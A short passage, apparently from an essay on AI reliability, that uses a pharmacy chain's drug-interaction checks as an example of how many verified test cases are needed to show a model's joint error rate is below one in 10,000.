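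A narrower use would be testable. Suppose a pharmacy chain uses a model to check whether two medicines are safe together, once from their typed names and once from a photograph of the boxes. To show that both answers are wrong in fewer than one case in 10,000, the chain would have to test about 30,000 representative cases with verified answers and find no joint errors. That is feasible, but the chain would have to repeat the test whenever the developer replaced the model.
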